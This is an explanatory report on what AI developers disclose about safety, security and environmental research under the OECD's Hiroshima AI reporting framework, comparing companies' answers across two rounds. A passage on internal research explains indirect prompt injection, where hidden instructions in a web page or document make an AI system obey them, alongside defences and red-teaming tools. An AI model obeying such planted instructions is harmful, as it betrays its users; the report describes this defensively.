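# What AI developers disclose about research and investment on safety, security and environmental risks

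## What are companies asked to report about research and investment?

Several of the companies that build advanced AI systems publish accounts of what they do to keep those systems from causing harm. Each account includes a part on research and investment, which covers the studies a company runs on the safety of its own models, the outside projects it supports, and its efforts to limit damage to workers, society or the climate. The main scheme for such accounts is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs at the request of the G7 group of large democracies. The OECD publishes companies' answers in full on its website. The first round, in 2025, produced 25 reports. The second round uses a revised questionnaire, which the OECD opened in May 2026, and its first reports appeared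 that October.

Much of the material in these reports is called safety research, meaning work intended to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Companies differ on what the term covers, and the first questionnaire does not give a definition they must all use.

### From a summit to a questionnaire

The scheme is named after the G7 summit that Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The leaders told their ministers to open talks on generative AI before the end of the year, covering subjects such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. According to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations thinking of taking part, the talks produced two main documents: guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. G7 leaders agreed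 to both on 30 October 2023, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that is one of the process's partner organisations.

The code of conduct lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. These include assessing and reducing risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and adopting risk management policies. The others cover security controls, labels for AI-generated content, research on risks, using AI on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and protecting personal data and intellectual property.

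Under Action 8, the G7 asks developers to prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and investment in measures that work. The explanatory text extends the action to environmental and climate impacts and encourages companies to share their research. The G7 did not specify how much spending counts as priority, so a reader cannot tell from the code whether a developer should spend one per cent or thirty per cent of its research budget on safety. Action 6 also covers investment in security, including physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, so a company that spends heavily on protecting its models from theft can claim credit under either action.

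Other voluntary pledges contain similar language. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House they would prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, including bias and threats to privacy. Sixteen companies made a similar promise in May 2024 in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists these commitments beside the G7 code on its *Voluntary commitments* page.

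It took more than a year for the G7 code to gain a standard reporting form. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers called for tools to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, then tested it between July and September. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records 20 participating organisations in ten countries, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing. The G7 settled the questions at the end of the year, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, launching it at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

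Critics objected from the start to making the framework voluntary. In June 2025, CAIDP welcomed the first company reports as a step towards accountability but urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. The framework is still voluntary, so companies can decline to report without breaking any rule.

### Four questions out of thirty-nine

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections on identifying risks, managing them and governing the organisation have eight questions each, together well over half of the total. Transparency has five questions and content labelling has two. Section 6, on research and investment, has four, numbered 6a to 6d, and the final section, on benefits to humanity, also has four. Nearly all the questions in the framework are answered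 in free text.

Question 6a is the broadest. The OECD asks how the organisation advances "research and investment" on safety and security, fairness and bias, disinformation, transparency, robustness (whether a system still works under unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and interpretability (how far people can account for a model's outputs and trace the workings behind them), and, as a catch-all, trustworthiness. The list uses "and/or", so a company can answer the question by writing about only one subject, such as fairness or defending its models against hackers.

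In question 6b, the OECD asks how a company collaborates on and invests in research to improve content authentication and provenance. These are techniques for establishing where a picture, recording or text came from and whether a machine made it, such as watermarks and signed records that travel with a file. The OECD asks in section 5 which of these techniques the company uses in its products.

Question 6c asks about the company's part in wider programmes, beyond its own. It asks whether the company participates in projects, collaborations and research investments that advance AI safety, security and trustworthiness, or that yield tools for evaluating and reducing risk. The question is worded as yes-or-no, but the form provides an open field. It also overlaps with 6a, because a grant to a university laboratory for work on robustness fits both and the wording doesn't settle where to report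 it. Counts of the projects under 6c in two reports may therefore cover different things.

Question 6d asks about research or investment "to minimize socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI", so job losses and the electricity use of data centres fall under the same question. At the start of section 7, the OECD asks a similar question about research and investment to maximise socio-economic and environmental *benefits*. Software that helps a utility forecast wind power belongs in section 7, while the electricity used by the company's own servers belongs under 6d. The two questions are easy to confuse, and a company that uses AI to help the climate has good reason to report that work under both.

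A company can answer all four questions without giving any numbers, such as how much it spends, how many people work on safety, or what share of its computing power they get. The questions have no set time period, so a company can list a project from three years ago alongside one that started last month. Companies also don't have to report whether their research produced a method, whether the method went into a product, or whether it reduced any risk there. "Investment" is undefined and could cover salaries, donations, shares in a start-up, or in-kind support (computing credits, model access or staff time instead of money).

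The form is more specific on other topics. On security, the OECD asks how often the company reviews its measures and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. On public documentation, it asks how often the company updates its reports and lists the kinds of evaluation result they might contain. It could as easily have asked for the number of full-time safety researchers, but companies might have refused to answer. In its instructions, headed *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary data, which usually includes research budgets at private companies. It also estimates that the whole questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how readily the information is available. That is enough time to collect existing descriptions, but hardly enough for a large company to work out for the first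 time what it spends on safety across all its teams.

In section 4, the OECD also asks how the organisation shares research and best practices on managing risk. Someone looking for all the information on a company's research in a first-round report therefore has to read beyond section 6. The form ends with an attestation, a box the company ticks to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers without checking their substance.

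### Version 2.0

The OECD replaced this questionnaire on 28 May 2026, at an event alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It had to address complaints from small firms that the form was burdensome and from readers that the answers were hard to compare. Nadgir, Tabassi and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, concluded that the first framework's flexibility had let very different organisations take part but had limited readers' ability to tell real differences between firms from differences in how they report.

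The OECD (2026) said at the launch that a pilot with organisations from seven countries had shaped the revision. Some reporting companies also helped draft it. Microsoft told IT Brief UK that it had contributed to an informal OECD-led task force behind the new version.

The most visible change is that respondents now begin by stating their role. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* defines model developers as organisations that design, build and train models, application developers as those that integrate models into products or services, and deployers as those that use AI systems in real settings, as a hospital or a bank might. An organisation can tick more than one role. All respondents use the same form, and symbols beside each question show which roles it suits. For example, the questions on risk classification are marked for all three roles, while those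 on secure testing and copyright are marked only for developers.

Organisations can also choose to report their size in one of four bands: under 10 employees, 10 to 49, 50 to 249, and 250 or more. These bands are useful for distinguishing between small firms, but they put a company with 300 employees in the same class as one with 200,000. Readers therefore can't use them to compare a large developer's research effort with its resources.

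Companies used to describe how they identify risks in long written answers, but they can now tick items on a list and add text below. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says this makes the answers easier to compare, since readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out. The OECD went further in its press release and called the answers "comparable information". Answers about research are only partly comparable, because a tick shows that a company does some research but not how much, so a company with one part-time researcher ticks the same box as one with several hundred.

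Version 2.0 of the form keeps the seven sections, and research and investment is still the sixth. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications warns newcomers that some of the questions within the sections have changed. Questions are now numbered continuously through the form, so "question 6" is no longer about research and investment but about collaboration with outsiders, and it falls in the first section. Anyone comparing a first-round report with a second-round one therefore has to match questions by subject.

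Several of the changes in the first section bear directly on research:

- Among the practices for finding risks, a company can now tick internal and external research initiatives that are independent of any particular model, system or application. The first questionnaire had no such item.
- Research grants and contracts appear among the ways of encouraging people to disclose risks and incidents, next to paid rewards for finding software flaws. Earlier, the OECD asked only in general terms whether incentive programmes existed.
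- On collaboration, the company fills in a grid. It marks each kind of partner, such as universities, AI safety institutes, independent auditors or civil society groups, as a standing relationship or an occasional one, and then describes examples in free text.

The grid is more detailed than its predecessor because it separates permanent arrangements with a university from occasional ones, but it still does not cover what either side contributes. The collaboration question, which covered "systemic risks" in 2025, now covers risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". This change brings harm to jobs and livelihoods, one subject of the old question 6d, closer to a part of the form that is mainly about technical danger.

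Other additions reflect technology and pledges that came after the code. The OECD now asks about AI agents, which take actions and use tools with little supervision, and about the risks that arise when several agents interact. A box on testing models in under-represented languages reflects a commitment companies made at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, and a note on risk thresholds refers to the Seoul commitments. Respondents can name the tools and metrics they use from a catalogue the OECD maintains.

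Companies that sell in Europe will have much of this material ready. The French non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Its results, in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, show that 80 per cent of the questions touch on EU requirements, and that 58 per cent of those, or a little under half of the whole form, have strong or partial alignment. Unlike the EU material, the Hiroshima reports are public.

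### Who reports, and who does not

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports. The first 25 were published between February and December 2025. Of the 35 later reports, 31 went online together on 2 October 2026, although organisations had submitted them between June and September, and the other four followed in November.

Sixteen organisations, counting Google, appear in both rounds, so readers can follow each one's answers over time. The sixteen include most of the large American participants and several Japanese companies, among them Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. Nine first-round participants had not returned by the end of November, including Amazon, SoftBank, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21.

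The newcomers have changed the makeup of the group. No French organisation reported in 2025, and ten did in 2026, the year of France's G7 presidency. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both rounds. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or deploy AI agents, so most have AI risks of their own to manage. But few train large models. For a transport operator, "research on AI safety" may mean carefully trying out a supplier's product, and averages over all 35 reports reveal little about frontier laboratories.

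Among the large developers the record is as follows.

| Developer | First round | Second round, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025 | October 2026 (probable) |
| Amazon | October 2025 | None, though it pledged to report |
| Cohere | None | October 2026 |
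| Mistral AI | None | None, though it pledged to report |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

The OECD list has one American row without a name in each round. The first is certainly Google's, because Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes the company among the 25 participants, and every other name on the ministry's list matches a named row on the OECD's. The second is very likely Google's too, by the same pattern.

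Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among the organisations that pledged at the May launch to complete a report under version 2.0. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number of pledges at 57. Six months later, only about twenty of those organisations had a second-round report online. The others have not necessarily broken their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. At the launch, the OECD encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. By November, it was giving 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for a forthcoming analytical report. Amazon, unlike Mistral, has reported once. Its report dates from 31 October 2025, and the OECD expects a new one every twelve months.

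Meta and xAI have never reported and were not among the named pledgers. IBM has no report on the list either, although it belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of companies and institutions that support the Hiroshima process. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing, but they may not be eligible, since the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits participation to organisations based in eligible jurisdictions.

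## What have companies said about their safety and security research?

In the first round, the large AI developers answered the same questions about safety research in very different ways. Microsoft wrote several pages, while Anthropic referred readers to sections of its own website. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI published their reports on 15 April 2025, and Google published its report three days later.

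These answers date from April 2025, and the companies may have changed any of them since. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again in October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere joined them.

### The answers of April 2025

In response to the broad question 6a, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) names four areas of the company's own research: robustness and red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), transparency and interpretability, bias and fairness, and misuse. It links to examples, including a 2023 study in which one language model wrote explanations of what individual neurons in another were doing. It also lists ways OpenAI supports outside research, including grants and fellowships, partnerships with academic laboratories and non-profits, and challenge programmes that encourage people to test models. It doesn't name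 any recipients, partners or sums for this outside work.

OpenAI answered question 6c, on collaborative projects, only with "See response to question 5b)". Its answer to 5b, which is about labelling AI-generated content, covers its seat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes the standard for signed records in media files. It also covers watermarks, a $2 million fund for AI education that OpenAI set up with Microsoft, and a task force on synthetic content at NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI gave the same reference for 6b, where it fits because 6b is about content provenance. The reference in 6c is most likely a copying error.

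OpenAI describes relevant collaborations elsewhere on the form. In its answer on testing, it names the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, as outside testers of its models. In another answer, it describes a grant programme for research on protecting AI systems from cyberattack. Someone who compared companies on 6c alone would wrongly conclude that OpenAI did almost no joint work on safety.

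Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to other material. For question 6a, it lists five sections of the Transparency Hub, a part of Anthropic's website, on subjects such as identifying risks, technical standards and research for public benefit. For question 6c, it lists one section, on assessing and reducing risk. This approach makes sense because Anthropic has signed several sets of voluntary commitments with overlapping demands, and one set of pages is easier to keep accurate than several separate reports.

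However, the pages change. By July 2026, the risk section of the hub covered a framework that Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The governor signed that law in September 2025, five months after Anthropic submitted its Hiroshima answers. A reader who follows the 6c pointer today therefore finds text that did not exist when Anthropic attested to its report, and would need an archived copy of the hub to see what the company was attesting to in April 2025.

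Anthropic writes out a few answers in full. In one, on governance, it says that it builds frontier language models both to do empirical safety research and to deploy commercial products. By that description, part of the cost of training a new model is a cost of safety research, but it would be hard to say how much.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) groups the company's research on risk under mapping, measuring and managing risks, and describes individual studies in each group. It also describes a fellowship programme on AI and society, in which 24 fellows from universities and industry work with Microsoft staff on 13 research collaborations. One project studies the difficulties that people working on responsible AI face in practice, and its findings are intended for use in debates about regulation.

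Some of the work in Microsoft's answer is not obviously safety research. The answer includes PromptWizard, a tool that automatically rewrites the instructions given to a language model to improve its performance. Microsoft tested it on more than 45 tasks. On five datasets, average accuracy fell only from 87 to 81.9 per cent when the tool had five examples to learn from instead of 25. This is useful to customers who want accurate answers at lower cost, but it is only loosely connected with preventing harm. The answer also covers Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab, set up in 2024 to improve the capabilities, reliability and efficiency of AI systems. The OECD's broad wording allows such entries.

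Microsoft repeats much of its answer to 6a word for word in 6c, including the 13 collaborations and the 24 fellows. It then refers the reader to 6a for details and says that its further examples are not exhaustive. Anyone counting projects across both answers would count the fellowship programme twice.

Google wrote less than Microsoft but was more specific than OpenAI. In its answer to 6a, Google (2025) describes research on new capabilities such as AI agents, on emerging risks and on misuse, and links to individual papers. Under 6c it lists joint research on subjects including children, misinformation and human rights, followed by a programme of academic awards. The report mistakenly refers readers to answer 1h, instead of 1f, for an account of Google's AI Safety Fund.

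### Research inside the companies

The most informative entries describe a particular problem and what researchers did about it, as Microsoft's does for indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it obeys them as if they came from its user. Microsoft reports that its researchers, working with academics, built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) to measure how vulnerable language models are to these attacks, and released it on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also identified two promising defences. One helps the model distinguish the user's request from outside material, and the other explicitly reminds it not to follow instructions in that material.

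Outside researchers can download the benchmark and repeat the work, so this entry is unusually easy to check. The description leaves out whether Microsoft's own products use either defence and how many attacks still get through.

Google addressed the same threat, indirect prompt injection, by attacking its own systems. It trained AI agents to search for weaknesses in other AI systems, then used this automated red teaming to assess how vulnerable its own systems were and to choose protections. Google's account relates more directly to its products than Microsoft's does, but it gives outsiders less to test. Neither account includes a success rate for the attacks, so readers can't tell which company's systems are better protected.

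Microsoft also describes research that informed its internal guidance. Its researchers studied the risks of people using conversational AI for social and emotional support. They recommended that systems make clear they are not human, especially on sensitive subjects, and direct users to help they can act on. According to Microsoft, the team that oversees sensitive uses of AI works with these researchers when it drafts advice for engineers building such systems. This example is valuable because most of the research entries describe nothing beyond publication, although Microsoft doesn't name a product that changed as a result.

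Publication counts are harder to interpret because similar figures can cover different kinds of work. Google reports that it has published more than 300 papers on responsible AI. Elsewhere on the form, it gives the same figure and says many of the papers are relevant to addressing or managing risk, which implies that some are not. Microsoft also reports over 300 papers, but these are by outside researchers in a programme that gives academics access to large AI models. They cover many themes, and one of the programme's three goals is faster discovery in the natural sciences.

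### Money and computing for outside researchers

Grants are one of the main ways companies support safety research they do not control. The clearest example is the AI Safety Fund, which Google set up with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The fund began with $10 million and supports researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups to develop new ways of evaluating and red teaming advanced models.

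This entry describes who can receive the money and what it is for, but not how much of the $10 million came from Google. Shared funds can also be counted twice. OpenAI and Microsoft each include their joint $2 million education fund in their own report, so adding up the sums across reports would count it as $4 million.

A programme's name can also be a poor guide to its subject. Google mentions its 2024 Academic Research Awards in answer to the question about safety collaborations. The awards cover five topics:

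- benchmarks for climate problems
- AI in education
- the use of Google's models on systems and infrastructure problems
- "society-centered AI"
- trust and safety, including digital safety online

The last of these clearly belongs under 6c, and the fourth may too. The other three are mainly about beneficial uses of AI. Google doesn't break the awards down by topic in its answer, so the share that went to safety is unknown.

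In-kind support is also hard to count as safety and security funding when it covers many fields. In January 2024 Microsoft said it would support the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a programme led by the US National Science Foundation that gives academics and non-profits access to computing and data. Microsoft committed $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, and by April 2025 had provided 38 grants. The recipients work on protein design, drug discovery, earth sciences, education and agriculture, among other fields, as well as on new approaches to AI privacy, safety and security.

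The $20 million therefore covers AI research in general, and counting it as Microsoft's spending on safety would be a mistake, even though it appears in the answer to a question about safety. The credits may still do more for safety than their subject list suggests, because academics who study large models often lack the computing power to run them. Microsoft makes this argument itself, saying that university research could otherwise fall behind research at private companies.

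Companies also pay outsiders for individual findings. Since November 2010, Google has run a reward programme for people who report security flaws, and it has updated the programme to cover problems in AI products. OpenAI and Microsoft run similar schemes, and Anthropic runs a private one. These payments support security research, but companies describe them in their answers on incident reporting rather than in the research section.

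### Industry bodies and government institutes

All four developers belong to industry bodies that work on AI safety or security, and much of the collaboration they report is membership in such bodies. OpenAI lists eight groups or standards efforts it contributes to, including the Frontier Model Forum, C2PA and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Anthropic reports that it is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum and has signed an agreement with other members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

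Membership is easy to confirm because these bodies usually publish member lists, but the size of a company's contribution is much harder to establish. One member might supply several engineers and write most of a standard while another attends a meeting every few months, and both could report their participation in the same words. Microsoft discloses a little more about its role in C2PA, which it has co-chaired since the group began.

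Companies sometimes describe what the groups they belong to have produced. Google reports that MLCommons, of which it is a founding member, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate with more than 24,000 prompts. Some of the prompts are hidden, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test questions. Readers can look up the benchmark and judge its quality, but they cannot tell from it how much of the work was Google's.

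Government institutes can test a company's models without depending on the company for income. In August 2024, OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the US and UK institutes covering joint research, testing and evaluation. OpenAI says outside testers add a check on major risks. It includes their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards (documents published with a model that describe its tests and limits), so OpenAI decides which findings to publish there. Its two examples, both on the o1 model, are tests by the private organisations METR and Apollo, so they don't show readers what the government institutes found.

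Outside groups, including domain experts and an unnamed government body, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 model. According to Google, the groups designed their own methods, and some worked full-time while others spent one or two days a week on the testing. Few entries in any of the reports give the time testers spent. Google did not state how many groups there were or whether their results delayed or changed the release.

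Microsoft also describes a study of how criminals misuse AI services, which its Digital Crimes Unit leads together with the US Secret Service and Germany's Federal Criminal Police. Europol, the EU's police agency, pays for the project. The project is evidence of collaboration, but its funding is public and should not count as Microsoft's own investment.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), a government body, lists eleven companies in a task force on testing AI systems for safety. They include NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft, all of which reported to the OECD in the first round. In the 2025 financial year, the members discussed problems with the existing environment for safety evaluations and what functions to add to it, and they contributed to a report.

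With this kind of record, readers don't have to rely on a company's word that it took part, but they can't tell who did most of the work. The task force had no lead company, and the institute says the discussions took place on an equal basis.

### Tools that anyone can use

Companies also release some of the software that comes out of their safety research. Microsoft's PyRIT, released in February 2024, helps people red-team generative AI systems. A tester supplies some initial prompts, and the software produces more and scores the system's responses. Microsoft reported that PyRIT had received over 2,000 stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like, and that developers had copied it more than 200 times for use in their own work.

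Of the activities in the reports, open tools are the easiest for outsiders to examine. Anyone with the technical skills can run PyRIT, look for faults in it and see when Microsoft last updated it. The usage figures are weaker evidence, because people can star or copy a project without using it. Even heavy use would not show how many flaws people found with the tool or whether they fixed them.

Google has also released safety tools for other developers to use. ShieldGemma is a set of models that detect hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content in an AI system's inputs and outputs. SynthID Text adds a watermark to text as a model generates it. Google made the code public so that other developers can watermark their own models' text and recognise it later. The tool can't detect AI-written text in general, only text from models whose developers have added the watermark.

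In April 2025 Microsoft built the open tool PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its service for developing AI applications, where paying customers can use it to simulate attacks and produce reports. This may well bring safety testing to more developers, but it also means that the same work can count as both product development and a contribution to public safety research.

### The OECD's analysis of the first round

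The OECD published its own analysis of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, on 25 September 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito examined submissions from 20 organisations on the questionnaire's main themes, including safety research, and called their findings preliminary. The analysis relies on the companies' own answers, so it can show which practices they reported but not how well those practices worked.

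The paper's count of 20 matches the reports that were online at the time: seven from Japan, six from the United States, two each from Canada and Germany, and one each from Israel, Korea and Romania. Five more, including those from Amazon and Hitachi, arrived between October and December, too late for the analysis. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes all 25 first-round reports as analysed in the paper, but this cannot be correct given the dates. The correct figure to cite is 20, and the paper's findings may not apply to Amazon.

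The OECD (2025) said in a press release that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and mitigate risks". These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and the use of AI tools to understand how models behave and make them more reliable.

Microsoft describes an automated process that uses two other AI models to test a system. One plays a hostile user in conversations with the system, and the other judges each conversation against instructions written by human experts. Microsoft compares these judgements with human ones and adjusts the instructions where they differ. The results measure how often the system produces harmful content, and product teams use them to decide on protections. In 2024 Microsoft extended the process to cover election information and the reproduction of protected material such as song lyrics and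 news. It also added speech transcription so that it could test audio.

This supports the OECD's finding that companies use AI to test AI. The claim that they do so "increasingly" is harder to justify, because there is no earlier round of reports to compare with. Evidence of a trend has to come from companies' own accounts of how their methods have improved, and companies have an interest in describing progress.

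The 20 organisations included telecommunications companies, advisory firms and a school, and the OECD distinguished between the larger technology firms and the rest. A finding about "many organisations" may therefore not hold for the frontier laboratories.

In a summary of the findings, the OECD also called the reports a sign of a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". They are weak evidence of such a shift, because every organisation in the sample had volunteered to report. The OECD argues more convincingly in the same summary that companies can learn from concrete examples of what their peers do. Microsoft's account of its testing process could help a smaller developer build something similar, whereas OpenAI's statement that it funds grants and fellowships is too general to help.

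### The reports of October 2026

Of the reports published online in October 2026, the OECD lists Anthropic's under the second quarter of the year and those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere under the third. Anthropic therefore probably finished its answers in June, soon after the new form opened and about three months before they were published.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, which is separate from its Hiroshima report, describes an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, set up to expand research on priority risks. IT Brief UK, summarising the same report in September 2026, added that Microsoft had worked on evaluations with government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore during the previous year. In a passage on future plans in its April 2025 Hiroshima report, Microsoft had mentioned only partnerships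 with government research bodies, "such as AI institutes". Because the four countries are now named, readers can ask each institute for its own account of the work.

In February 2026, OpenAI contributed to The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute that supports independent research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Business Today (2026) reported that the contribution brought the fund's total support to more than £27 million. OpenAI argued that outside teams can explore ideas that companies might not pursue themselves. It gave a recipient, date and purpose for this contribution, details that were missing from its April 2025 answer on grants.

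Cohere agreed in 2025 to collaborate on research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The agreement also covered government use of Cohere's products. Readers would want to know how much of the partnership is research rather than sales, and whether the institute may publish what it finds about Cohere's models.

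All of these disclosures came from outside the Hiroshima reporting framework, so they don't show how specific the companies were in their October answers, but they do make those answers easier to judge. If OpenAI names The Alignment Project and its government testers where the OECD asks about partners, it will have fixed the weakest part of its 2025 report. Microsoft's report was already detailed, and the company could improve it most by stating how many of its research grants concern safety. For Anthropic, the main question is whether it wrote its answers out in full or at least gave dates for the web pages it relied on.

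Name changes can also complicate this comparison, because a partner that seems new in a 2026 report may be an old one renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Cohere's October 2026 answers can only serve as a baseline for its next report.

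## What do companies disclose about environmental risks, and do the figures match?

Four large developers answered question 6d, on socio-economic and environmental risks, in April 2025. Only Google and Microsoft mentioned the environment, and neither gave figures for its AI's electricity use, water use or emissions. Some developers have published such figures elsewhere, but they differ widely, partly because the companies count different things.

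### Answers to question 6d

OpenAI wrote only about economics and society and did not mention energy, water or emissions. It described joint research with academics and think tanks on the effects of advanced AI, much of it at an early stage, and new work under a chief economist who had joined in November 2024. When the OECD asked in section 7 about research to increase environmental benefits, OpenAI referred readers back to this answer and added material on training courses and economic policy, again without mentioning the environment.

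Anthropic named two sections of its Transparency Hub, "Public Benefit Research and Support" and "Economic Impact Research". It gave the same two sections in answer to the question on benefits in section 7. Neither title refers to the environment, and a reader of the report can't tell whether Anthropic had environmental research to describe or chose the most closely related pages it had.

Google answered in two sentences. It directed readers to its research website, which lists climate and sustainability as one of several themes, and gave one example, a study of emissions from its TPUs, the chips it designs for AI. The researchers calculated how much carbon dioxide each generation of chips releases per unit of computing, from manufacture through use to disposal. They found that newer chips release roughly a third as much as older ones.

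The chip study directly answers the environmental half of 6d, and outsiders can examine its method. But a threefold gain in efficiency doesn't lower total emissions if Google runs more than three times as much computing, and Google gave no total.

Microsoft wrote the longest of the four answers and built it around its playbook on AI and sustainability, updated in January 2025. The playbook is mainly about using AI to speed up environmental progress, but the OECD had asked about risks from AI.

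### Footprint, benefits and clean power

Microsoft's answer covers three different activities: cutting AI's own environmental footprint, using AI to solve environmental problems, and buying clean electricity.

Microsoft's clearest disclosure about AI's own footprint is its use of low-carbon building materials, such as cross-laminated timber, in data centres, which lowers emissions from construction. Microsoft did not state how many buildings use the timber or how much carbon it saves. Google's chip study also addresses AI's own footprint.

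Most of Microsoft's other examples are uses of AI to help the environment. MatterGen and MatterSim help researchers design and test new materials. SPARROW collects images and sound recordings of wildlife in remote areas, and other tools help people manage farms and water supplies. None of these tools reduces the electricity that Microsoft's servers use. Any savings will come in other organisations' operations, where they are hard to measure. Eric Masanet, who studies the carbon emissions of AI at the University of California, Santa Barbara, discussed such savings in *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026), a report by the American public radio programme Marketplace. He accepted that AI could bring savings across society but said nobody knows whether they will be real, or large enough to offset the data centres.

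Microsoft reported an agreement with the investment firm Brookfield that aims to add 10.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity to the grid. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, and wind and solar plants produce much less than that on average. If the new plants ran at 30 per cent of capacity, a reasonable assumption, they would generate about 28 million megawatt-hours a year. Microsoft used 37 million megawatt-hours in 2025, according to Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, so this is a large agreement even for a company of Microsoft's size. But the agreement does not show how much electricity Microsoft's AI uses, or whether that use is growing faster than the supply of clean power.

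The rest of the answer covers the socio-economic half of the question. It includes digital and AI skills training for more than 14 million people, and Fairlearn, a free toolkit for checking whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others.

The OECD's own analysis of 20 first-round reports, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, adds little on the environment. Its summary lists themes such as risk management, transparency and safety research, but no separate environmental theme.

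### The question in the second round

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft answered a reworded question in the reports the OECD published on 2 October 2026. In question 29 of version 2.0, the OECD asks whether an organisation pursues research or investment "related to socio-economic or environmental considerations". The form has a box to tick for each, followed by a space for examples. The environmental box mentions energy use, computational efficiency and resource use.

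The separate boxes are an improvement because readers can see at once whether a company claims to do any environmental work. In 2025 they had to read OpenAI's whole answer to find that it claimed none. The examples beside the box also direct companies towards the footprint of AI itself.

The new question is weaker in other ways. The OECD no longer asks about work to *minimise* environmental risks, so a company can satisfy the question with a study that measures energy use without reducing it. It also dropped the separate question about environmental benefits from section 7. A company that makes AI tools for wind farms may well describe them under question 29 instead, which would mix benefits and risks, as Microsoft's first answer did.

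The OECD still doesn't ask for any amounts, so for figures readers have to look at what companies publish outside the Hiroshima reporting framework.

### Figures for a single prompt

Google published a detailed account of its AI's energy use in August 2025, four months after its Hiroshima answer. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), its researchers measured machines that were serving real users of the Gemini app, instead of testing a chip in isolation. They added up four parts of the electricity use:

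- the AI chips while they are working, which account for 58 per cent of the total
- the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines, 25 per cent
- spare machines that Google keeps running in case demand jumps or others fail, 10 per cent
- data centre overheads, mainly cooling and losses in power conversion, 8 per cent

The researchers estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used a total of 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half. They also estimated that it emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops.

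They compared this with a narrower method, similar to those used in other studies, that counts only the active AI chips. It gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, less than half as much. The broader method attributes about 0.14 watt-hours to the chips alone, so the two methods must differ in more than which equipment they count.

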